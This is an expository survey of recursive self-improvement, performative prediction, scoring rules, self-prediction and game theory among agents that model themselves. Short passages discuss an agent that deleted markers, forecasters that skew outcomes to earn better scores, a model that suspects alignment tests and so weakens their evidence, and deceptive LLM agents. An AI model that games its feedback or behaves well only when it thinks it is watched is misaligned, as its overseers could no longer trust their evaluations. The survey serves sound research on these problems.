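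Testing is hard because a benchmark covers only part of what people want from a system. Schaul argues that a closed system can master any skill if its feedback stays in line with its designers' aims, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough resources. The agent that deleted the markers failed the first condition, and the 503-line program for household tasks failed the second. In mathematics, a proof checker can give reliable feedback even on statements that the system invents, but no comparable checker exists for good judgement or honesty.

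The second premise is already partly true, since AI writes a share of the code at Google DeepMind. Inventing methods is harder to learn than programming because feedback is scarce, and testing an idea may take a long and expensive training run. But human researchers learned to do it with equally scarce feedback, so this is a reason to expect delay rather than permanent failure.

If both premises hold, an AGI would be able to change itself, but it might not do so, especially if a change threatened its goals. The argument also does not show that each improvement would make the next one easier. Existing systems already improve themselves on a small scale, so self-improvement does not depend on AGI. If a system must match people at AI research to count as an AGI, the second premise is true by definition, and the remaining question is whether anyone will build such a system. The argument does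 not show that an AGI would need introspection either, since it could work on a copy of itself as it would on any other program.

### An old dispute about running out of steam

People have long disagreed about whether self-improvement could continue indefinitely. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) begins with Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write an intelligent program. Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind instead and then teaching it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field, listed self-improvement as one of seven topics to study.

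The programs that followed repeatedly stopped making progress. Some learned from experience but only within a narrow area, while more general ones "learned" only when people programmed them. Two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest to the learning that researchers wanted, but they also stopped improving. Many researchers came to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

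Hall asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. Being able to build an equal is not enough, because people could build a machine exactly as clever as themselves, and it could do the same, without either being able to build anything cleverer.

Hall gives three arguments against universality. The first is that no known animal, including humans, improves itself without limit. The second is that when Hall wrote, every attempt to build a machine that does so had failed. The third is that any learner needs built-in assumptions, which speed up learning but narrow what it can learn.

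On the other side, Hall notes that similar reasoning would have predicted that evolution would stall at single-celled life. He finds an argument about science most convincing. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their assumptions and die, yet the scientific community keeps replacing old theories with better ones and has no obvious upper limit. Because its members have different assumptions, the community can find assumptions that work even when most individuals are wrong. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive uses variety in a similar way.

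This argument supports unlimited learning better than unlimited improvement of the learner. Science has given people better theories and instruments, but it hasn't redesigned their brains, and it has relied on experiments as well as thought.

Hall expected any takeoff to be fairly slow because machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community, and because hardware was still scarce. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming was among the first skilled jobs that AI learned to do well, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay.

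### Whether resistance would stop the growth

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses mathematics to argue that self-improvement would slow down. His target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a machine which improves itself could undergo an "intelligence explosion". In Bostrom's model, the growth of intelligence $I$ equals the effort that goes into improving the system, $O$, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, $R$:

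$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

If the system contributes to the work in proportion to its intelligence $I$, and people contribute $\beta$, then $O = \alpha I + \beta$. With a constant resistance of $k$, intelligence grows exponentially. If $\alpha / k$ is 0.1 per month and people contribute nothing, intelligence doubles about every seven months.

Benthall objects that resistance may increase as the easy improvements run out. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, then

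$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

and the rate of growth levels off at $\alpha_o / \alpha_r$. Intelligence then increases by a steady amount instead of a steady percentage, and there is no explosion.

To find out how resistance behaves in practice, Benthall considers prediction, which he regards as part of what any system must improve to become more intelligent. The quality of a Bayesian reasoner's predictions depends on four factors:

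| Factor | How the reasoner could improve it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Follow Bayes' rule more exactly | A perfect calculation |
| Speed | Find faster algorithms | The speed of the hardware |
| Prior | No reliable way without data | A prior that matches the true process |
| Data | Observe more, or more informative, events | None known |

A system might improve its accuracy and speed by rewriting its own algorithms, but resistance to further improvement becomes infinite as each approaches its limit. Benthall treats the prior's resistance as infinite from the start, because changing the prior without data would be a guess and could make the predictions worse. The remaining ways to improve are better data and faster hardware, which a system has to get from the outside world. Benthall concludes that rewriting algorithms could not produce an intelligence explosion, and that people who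 worry about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

However, a limit on improvement does not by itself make improvement slow. Suppose that resistance is $R = k/(1 - I/L)$, which becomes infinite when intelligence reaches a limit $L$. If the system supplies all the effort, so that $O = \alpha I$, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{k}\, I \left(1 - \frac{I}{L}\right)$$

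Suppose human level is 1 and the limit is 1,000. Nobody can measure intelligence on such a scale, but the numbers illustrate the equation. A system at human level grows at 99.9 per cent of the rate it would have without a limit. At ten times human level it grows at 99 per cent of that rate, and only at 500 times human level does the figure fall to 50 per cent. If the limit were 1.2, a system at human level would grow at a sixth of the unlimited rate. The outcome therefore depends on how far the limit is above human level, which Benthall does not estimate.

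The claim about the prior is also weaker for real machines than for ideal Bayesian reasoners, because a real machine can find some bad assumptions just by thinking. It can also get data by experimenting on copies of itself, as most of the self-modifying agents do.

Benthall's point about data is harder to answer. A machine cannot find out whether a drug works just by rewriting its own code, and some ideas in AI research also need long experiments. If each improvement required a month-long training run, a machine that thought a thousand times faster than people would still wait a month for each result, unless it could test the same idea with a shorter experiment.

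## Forecasts made by, and about, a system that affects the outcome

A machine that tests a change to its own code can usually assume that predicting the result will not alter it. Forecasts about people can alter the result, because people may hear them and react. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses a standard example in which an economist foresees a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. The forecast is self-defeating because growers believe it and plant something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. A forecast that a bank will fail can be self-fulfilling, because depositors who believe it withdraw their money.

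Two papers from 1954 showed that it is often possible to publish a correct forecast of an outcome that the forecast itself affects, even though every correction to the forecast would cause a new reaction.

### When a correct public forecast exists

Suppose that forecasting a wheat price of $P$ dollars leads to an actual price of $R(P) = 9 - 0.5P$ dollars. A forecast of \$4 makes growers plant less, and the actual price is \$7. A forecast of \$7 makes them plant more, and the actual price is \$5.50. But a forecast of \$6 comes true, because it is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it.

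Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a fixed point exists if the quantity has finite upper and lower limits and people's reactions change continuously with the forecast. Herbert Simon applied the same idea to elections. For a single probability, let $f(p)$ be the true chance of an event after someone publishes the probability $p$. Since $f(0)$ cannot be below 0 and $f(1)$ cannot be above 1, the difference $f(p) - p$ is at least zero when $p = 0$ and at most zero when $p = 1$. If $f$ has no jumps, the difference is zero for some $p$, and publishing that $p$ gives a correct forecast. Forecasts of several quantities at once require a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

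There may be more than one fixed point. Suppose a bank fails if and only if both of its large depositors withdraw their money, and each withdraws independently with probability $p$, the published chance of failure. The true chance of failure is then $p^2$. A forecast of 0.5 produces a chance of 0.25, but forecasts of 0 and 1 are both correct. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either of these, although the bank survives if the forecast is 0 and fails if it is 1.

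*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a bank run with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If a newspaper starts at 59 per cent and keeps correcting its forecast to match the resulting chance, the forecast drifts down to 10, whereas if it starts at 61, the forecast drifts up to 90. In the terms of the essay *FixDT*, the outer two points are attractive and the middle one is repulsive.

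Honest corrections can therefore lead to the worse outcome. *FixDT* describes a hypothetical news network that finds about 5 per cent more bank runs than it forecasts, raises its forecasts accordingly, and so causes more runs. The network could deliberately publish lower numbers, but viewers who noticed might adjust them back up.

### When no forecast is correct, or nobody can find it

Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Harel considers a mayoral election with ten voters, so a candidate's share must be a multiple of 10 per cent. Suppose four people always vote for the mayor and four always vote against. The other two vote for the mayor if the mayor's forecast share is below 50 per cent, and against otherwise. The mayor then gets 60 per cent if the forecast is below 50, and 40 per cent otherwise, so every forecast is wrong.

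This problem shrinks in a large electorate if people have different thresholds for reacting to a forecast. If a million voters each switch at a different forecast, the result changes by one vote at a time, and some forecast is correct to within one vote. The problem remains when many people share a threshold. Harel's examples include shoppers who resist prices of \$40 or more and voters who see only rounded percentages.

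There may also be a correct forecast that no one can find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. Michael (2015), in *Introspective Forecasting*, identifies conditions under which a forecaster can learn this through something like randomised trials. But some reactions are hard to learn from experience. In one of Harel's examples, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth and that no existing technology can stop it, but the announcement prompts an engineer to invent one that can.

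Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless predictions use only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Why a good score can reward a false forecast

Suppose that publishing a probability $p$ makes the true chance of an event

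$$q = 0.05 + 0.8p$$

The only accurate forecast is 0.25, because $0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.25$. Suppose also that the forecaster's penalty is the squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Here $(p-q)^2$ measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and $q(1-q)$ measures how uncertain the event is. If the forecast had no effect on $q$, the forecaster could reduce only $(p-q)^2$, and would do best by reporting the true chance. A scoring rule is proper if honest reports earn the best expected score. Most research on such rules assumes that forecasts do not influence events, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to McCarthy, who stated it explicitly in 1956. In this example the forecast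 does affect $q$, so the forecaster can also reduce the penalty by making the event more predictable.

| Report | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A forecaster who wants the best score will report 0, even though the event then has a 5 per cent chance of happening. Even a report of 1, which is wrong by 15 percentage points, scores better than the accurate forecast of 25 per cent. If the event were a charity meeting its fundraising target, the forecaster would have cut the charity's chance from 25 to 5 per cent to get a better score.

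Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring report is inaccurate in some situations, even when there is only one fixed point (a report that matches the chance it produces). If the true chance responds to the report according to a randomly chosen smooth function, then under fairly mild conditions a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never accurate. The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. With squared-error scoring, if the true chance changes steadily by a total of 0.2 as the report goes from 0 to 1, the best-scoring report is wrong by at most 0.1.

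For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small. But the stakes then have to vary enormously, such as by paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. Even a rule that produces nearly accurate reports can reward a forecaster for choosing one fixed point over another. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already constructed simple rules that discourage manipulation, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that the analysis covers only particular forms of influence.

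### Retraining until the forecast holds

Machine learning researchers call predictions that influence their targets performative. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They distinguish two standards for a model with parameters $\theta$. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data $Z$ that results from using the model, and $\ell$ its error:

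$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta) \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that results from its own use. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. In the scoring example, the stable forecast is 0.25 and the optimal one is 0.

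A forecaster can reach the stable forecast by repeatedly measuring the true chance and publishing it. Starting from 0, the next forecasts are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.122, with each round removing a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.25. The forecaster does not need to know that it influences the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining converges if the model's influence is weak enough and the error function has a suitable shape, and that stable and optimal models are then close together. Oesterheld and colleagues see a safety advantage in this kind of training because the forecaster does not choose a fixed point for any purpose, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts.

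When predictions strongly influence outcomes, repeated retraining can make the predictions grow without limit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video platform that promotes videos it expects people to watch for longer. Suppose a video would hold viewers for 2 minutes on its own merits, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of viewing through promotion. Starting from a prediction of 0, the successive predictions are 2, 5 and 9.5 minutes, and they keep growing. Hardt shows that penalising large predictions can prevent this. With a penalty that divides each new prediction by 4, the predictions settle at 0.8 minutes. The actual viewing time is then 3.2 minutes, so the prediction is inaccurate, but the platform can still rank its videos correctly because a video with twice the merit gets twice the prediction.

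Hardt also shows how to find a stable forecast without waiting for convergence, if the influence is linear and constant. The first two changes in the scoring example are 0.05 and 0.04. Their ratio, 0.8, is the strength of the influence, and the forecaster can use it to calculate 0.25 directly. The shortcut fails if the influence changes over time.

### The Predict-O-Matic and self-awareness

In 2019 Abram Demski wrote a story about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine built only to make accurate predictions, whose predictions begin to shape events. Readers debated whether such a machine would need to be aware of itself. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic (\$100 prize)*, argued that by default it would treat itself like any other object in the world. It might know that a machine called the Predict-O-Matic makes good predictions, but it would not know its own next prediction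 before making it. In the discussion, Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models, and that if the machine needs a model of itself, reusing its prediction machinery is simpler than learning a separate copy. Maxwell replied that having a brain does not give a person knowledge of neuroscience.

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, described ways a machine could arrive at fixed points without any special awareness of itself. In the simplest, people keep asking the same question, and the machine learns each time how they responded to its last answer. Its answers can then settle on a fixed point, as the wheat forecasts would settle on \$6.

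A machine may also predict a self-fulfilling prophecy without having a model of itself. It only needs to believe that some other predictor is reliable. Suppose machine A has to forecast an event that depends on what machine B will tell a minister. If B has always been right, A will reject any account of the future in which B is wrong. That leaves accounts in which B's forecast comes true after the minister has acted on it.

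Demski added the case of a person who often does what the machine predicts. The person becomes more predictable, the machine learns the new pattern, and the two settle into an unintended routine. Lukas Finnveden argued that training can have a similar effect, because it favours models whose predictions come true. This happens only if the training data include the consequences of the model's own predictions.

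A self-model would still make a difference, because a machine that can represent how people will react to its output can work out a fixed point before publishing anything, instead of approaching it over many rounds. It can also compare several fixed points and choose among them. In the scoring example, it could see at once that reporting 0 gives the best score. A machine without a self-model could also learn this by trial and error, if training reinforced the reports that scored well. So manipulation doesn't require a self-model, though having one lets a machine find an opportunity it has never tried. This self-model has to represent the machine's effect on the world, which doesn't require access to its internal states.

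Maxwell suggests asking for forecasts on the assumption that everyone will ignore them, so that the forecaster doesn't have to account for the forecast's own influence. Such forecasts are hard to check, because people can compare them with events only when everyone really does ignore them.

### Predicting a choice one has yet to make

An agent that predicts its own next choice has the greatest possible influence on the outcome, because it makes the choice. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is deciding between, which Levi described as deliberation crowding out prediction.

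One argument for this concerns betting. Suppose having tea instead of coffee is worth 50 cents to Ana. She would pay up to \$1 for a ticket that pays \$1 if she chooses tea, and up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if she chooses coffee, because she could then choose coffee and collect. If these prices were her probabilities, they would add up to 1.5, so her bets evidently do not measure how likely she thinks each choice is.

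Spohn also argued that such probabilities have no role in the decision. Ana needs to compare how good tea and coffee would be, and the chance that she will pick tea does not affect that comparison. Levi added that an agent sure of its own rationality would give zero probability to any option it judged inferior. In his view, something the agent is certain not to do is not an option, so the agent would have nothing left to decide.

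Alan Hájek replied that a poor way of measuring a probability doesn't show there is nothing to measure. A large bet on falling asleep within ten minutes may keep a person awake, but they can still have an opinion about how soon they will fall asleep. James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, accepts that people can assign probabilities to their own choices, but treats these probabilities as unusual because believing they will do something can help bring it about. Levi's argument from rationality is also weaker for an agent that knows it makes mistakes.

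Self-AIXI, the agent that is uncertain of its own policy, suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. It assigns a probability to its next action but doesn't use that probability when choosing the action, because it relies on self-prediction only for later actions. An agent can therefore have probabilities for a pending choice, though Spohn seems right that it doesn't need them to decide.

*FixDT* takes the opposite approach and has the probabilities determine the decision. If a robot's motor switches on with exactly the probability that the robot assigns to its switching on, then any probability the robot assigns is correct, so it can adopt whichever belief has the best results. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* takes a somewhat similar view of language models, interpreting their outputs as actions that reduce their prediction errors.

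However, such an agent may never learn what it can control. Suppose there are two fixed points, one good and one bad, and the agent has settled on the bad one. A false hypothesis that rules out the good fixed point can make the same prediction as the true hypothesis at the bad one, so it never loses credibility. Similarly, the swimmer who wrongly expects to sink never jumps in, and so never learns otherwise.

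### Wolpert's limits

Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* discusses a device built to do the opposite of any prediction revealed to it. The device is physically possible even in a world where the laws of nature determine everything. Like the environment that always does the opposite of what a reasoner predicts, it depends on information about the prediction, so a prediction kept in a sealed envelope could still be right.

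In 2008 David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, derived limits on any device that predicts, observes or remembers the world it belongs to. The limits hold even if nobody reveals a prediction. In a simple version, a device answers yes-or-no questions. It cannot correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?", so no device can be right about everything.

Two such devices cannot both be infallible about each other if people can set their questions independently. Suppose someone asks the first, "Will the other device answer yes?" and the second, "Will the other device answer no?" The first is right only if the two answers match, and the second is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right.

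The proof does not depend on speed, memory or the laws of physics, so a more powerful computer would not help. But it rules out only a guarantee of correct answers to every question. One of the devices might always be right about the other, and both might be right about almost everything else. The argument also applies only to definite answers, so a reasoner that could answer with a probability of one half would avoid the contradiction, though its answer would be less informative.

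### Forecasting a system that changes itself

People usually forecast a machine's behaviour from its record. If a machine completes 1,000 independent runs without a serious failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But if it rewrote itself after run 990, only ten of those runs come from the present version. From those ten alone, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

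The earlier runs may still be informative if someone can work out what changed. When a Darwin Gödel Machine agent gains a tool for viewing selected lines of a file, there is little reason to expect it to behave differently when it is not editing files. Changes to a network's weights are harder to assess because one edit can affect many abilities. A proof that every permitted edit preserves some property would cover even untested versions, but only for that property.

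A forecaster could instead study the whole series of versions and count how often past edits made things worse. This works if future edits resemble past ones, but they may not, because the system that proposes the edits is also changing and the easy improvements may come first. New methods are especially hard to forecast in detail, since anyone who could fully describe one in advance would already have invented it. Results can be easier to predict than methods. For example, one can expect a strong chess program to beat a beginner without knowing which moves it will play.

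Forecasts about an AI system can also affect it. Developers who read that their system is likely to fail at a task may retrain it, and a system that reads the forecast may change its own instructions. In the scoring example, the correct forecast was 0.25 because the reaction stayed the same. If the system changes how it reacts, the correct forecast changes too, and past reactions become a poor guide to it.

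Tests pose a further problem if a system behaves differently when it suspects that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The model did not necessarily act on this possibility. But suppose a model behaves well only when it considers that it might be in a test. If it did so in 96 per cent of tests, independently each time, it would pass ten in a row with probability $0.96^{10}$, or about 0.66. A model that always behaved well would pass them all, so ten passes would favour the well-behaved model by a factor of only 1.5. In ordinary use, where the first model might seldom consider that it was being tested, the two could behave very differently.

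## Strategic choice among agents that model themselves

Sometimes an agent has to forecast another agent that is trying to forecast it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player works out that the first will show heads, it will show tails. But if the first player works that out, it will show tails too, and so on without end.

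Reading each other's source code doesn't stop this regress. Fallenstein and colleagues consider two deterministic programs that have each other's code. Either could predict the other by running it, but if both do this, they loop forever and neither moves. A shared reflective oracle, which can answer at random when a fixed answer would be contradictory, breaks the loop. If both players use the oracle to choose the action with the best causal consequences, they play a Nash equilibrium, which in matching pennies means showing heads half the time. Every Nash equilibrium of a game results from some reflective oracle, so when a game has several equilibria, which oracle the players share determines which one they play. Real players have no such oracle and must learn about each other from experience.

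### Learning to predict another player

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually learn to predict future play accurately if they give some probability to the strategies their opponents are actually using (a grain of truth). Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed how hard this condition is to meet. Suppose that in repeated matching pennies each player considers every strategy that a short program could carry out, and can learn to predict any of them. Suppose also that one of these, a deterministic strategy $s$, is the first player's best choice. A program that runs $s$ and always shows the opposite coin would beat $s$ in every round, and it is barely longer than $s$, so it should be among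 the second player's strategies. If the first player could learn to predict this program, they could switch to a winning reply, so $s$ would not be the best choice. So either the first player cannot learn to predict all the strategies, or the best strategy is not among them. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy can be optimal only if every deterministic strategy it mixes is optimal too.

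The version published in 1997 concludes that in many games, players with suitably broad beliefs will each choose a strategy that their opponent was certain they would not use. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to a larger class of games. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) replies that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy on the list. This is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players gain by matching their choices, such as driving on the same side of the road.

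*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) covers players who need not be Bayesian. They play matching pennies for prizes such as ice cream and crisps, and neither knows how much the other values each prize. If both players make definite choices and both predict well, one will want to switch, as before. So for both to predict well, at least one must randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. That might require the opponent's chance of heads to be 0.4137, when the player's prediction is 0.41. A player can make only finitely many predictions from a given number of rounds, while the values of the prizes can vary continuously, so the probability of an exact tie is zero.

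Foster and Young prove that in games of this kind, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules the players use and however far ahead they plan. This is compatible with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem because a player who spreads probability smoothly over a continuous range of values gives each exact value zero probability, so the grain of truth that the theorem requires is missing. The proof assumes perfect rationality, so it does not cover players who are willing to randomise between two nearly equal options. An outsider may still find regularities that the players cannot use, since under some learning rules the overall share of heads approaches its equilibrium value.

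### Playing against someone similar

An agent may know something about its opponent before the game starts if the two are alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that my opponent runs a program much like mine and makes the same move as I do with probability $r$, whichever move I make. My expected points are then

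$$\text{cooperate: } 3r \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } r + 5(1-r) = 5 - 4r$$

Cooperating has the higher expected value when $r$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At $r = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 2.7 points and defecting 1.4.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so it recommends cooperating when $r$ is above 5/7. Causal decision theory considers only the action's effects. If my opponent will cooperate with probability $q$ and my move cannot influence this, I can expect $3q$ points from cooperating and $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$ from defecting. Defecting is better by $1 + q$ points, so causal reasoners defect whatever the value of $r$.

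The best argument for evidential reasoning is the case where an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. If both players run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 each. Neither can get 5 by defecting. Two evidential reasoners also do better than two causal reasoners, getting 3 points each instead of 1.

Causal reasoners can reply by imagining a friend who can see the other player's move and wants me to do well. The friend will want me to defect whether the other player has cooperated, so that I get 5 instead of 3, or defected, so that I get 1 instead of 0. It seems odd to ignore advice that I know a better-informed friend would give. Acting on a correlation can also be foolish. If people with flu tend to take aspirin, not taking aspirin is evidence that I don't have flu, but it doesn't prevent flu.

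Causal and evidential reasoners disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice. A causal reasoner holds the other player's move fixed, while an evidential reasoner holds the link between the two moves fixed.

Self-knowledge can narrow the disagreement. Suppose the players choose alike only because they share a trusting temperament. An agent that can observe its own temperament already knows what that implies about its opponent, so its choice may give it no further evidence. An evidential reasoner would then defect too. This doesn't work for exact copies, because the agent's evidence about its copy is the result of their shared calculation, which it cannot know before finishing the calculation.

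### Agents that predict themselves and the world together

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a general theory on evidential reasoning. Each hypothesis in their theory is a complete "universe" $\lambda$, which predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. If $h$ is the history so far, the agent's probability of observing $e$ after taking action $a$ is

$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h, a)\,\lambda(e \mid h, a)$$

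For an embedded Bayesian agent, the weight $w$ of each universe depends on the agent's action $a$. The agent therefore treats its action as evidence about the world, including other agents that may resemble it. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it learns from them only about its own policy.

In one of their examples, two identical agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each gives this a prior probability of $\alpha$. Let $m_k$ be the probability that an unrelated opponent would defect in all of the first $k$ rounds if both players kept defecting. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the opponent is a copy is

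$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once the probability that its opponent is a copy exceeds one half. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $m_k$ at first halves each round. The probability of a copy is then 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four. Both agents defect four times and cooperate from then on, which makes each still more confident that the other is a copy. But if 30 per cent of unrelated opponents would always defect, the probability of a copy never rises above 0.27 through mutual defection, and the agents defect forever.

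Whether identical agents cooperate can therefore depend on their prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high $\alpha$ because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. A prior that favours short descriptions, such as Solomonoff's, would support a high $\alpha$.

Since mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, the theory needs other kinds of equilibrium, partly based on earlier work by Spohn. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An *embedded equilibrium* also requires the agents to agree on what would happen if one of them acted differently. Mutual cooperation between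 copies can be an equilibrium of either kind.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games where everyone sees every move, embedded Bayesian agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth and rule out no possible history. If the agents also start with the same beliefs, their behaviour comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

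However, requiring that nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs is a weak condition. An agent that always cooperates never finds out what would happen if it defected. In more general settings, where agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, the researchers prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might keep doing something useless because it believes that anything else would be catastrophic. So unless the agents also explore, we can infer little about how well they will do from the fact that they converge to such an equilibrium.

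The theory is also highly idealised. It uses a reflective oracle, or a similar device called a reflective universal inductor, to guarantee a grain of truth for a wide range of universes. The agents that plan best look infinitely far ahead. Agents that plan only a few steps ahead and use self-prediction for the rest need the assumption about untried actions that Wyeth disputed in Self-AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues show that this assumption fails for Solomonoff's prior. Agents that look further ahead as time passes do not need the assumption.

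The theory also does not settle the dispute between evidential and causal reasoning. It uses evidential reasoning partly because this allows new forms of cooperation, and partly because today's AI models estimate the same kind of conditional probability. An agent without this kind of self-model could also end up cooperating in the same game because it falsely believed that its own moves caused its opponent's.

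### Programs that read each other

Readable source code can make cooperation rational even for causal reasoners, because changing one player's program can cause the other player's program to act differently. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, consider the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If one player submitted anything else, the other player's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1.

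This program is fragile, since an extra space in the opponent's code would make it defect. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues found a more flexible one in 2014, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs might seem likely to wait for each other forever, but they cooperate. Let $A$ mean that the first program cooperates and $B$ that the second does, and write $\Box$ for "it is provable that":

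$$A \leftrightarrow \Box B \qquad\qquad B \leftrightarrow \Box A$$

If "$A$ and $B$" is provable, each program will find the proof it needs, so both will cooperate. This reasoning can be carried out within the proof system, so the system proves "if '$A$ and $B$' is provable, then $A$ and $B$". Löb's theorem, which also makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor, then implies that the system proves "$A$ and $B$" itself. Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate.

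If its proof system proves only truths, such a program never cooperates with one that defects against it. The programs need not be identical, but each must be able to find its proof. A real program would have to stop searching for a proof at some point, and might then defect against a program that would have cooperated.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that, more generally, programs that respond to each other's code can sustain any achievable outcome in a single game if it gives each player at least what they could guarantee for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guarantee is 1 point. The outcomes can be very unequal. The paper also proposes using language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately when exact analysis is impractical.

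Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models handle such games. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time, and 84.2 per cent when they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name.

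In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them after seeing the opponent's code and the results. The researchers told some agents to maximise their points, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the agents mostly adapted by rewriting their programs between rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

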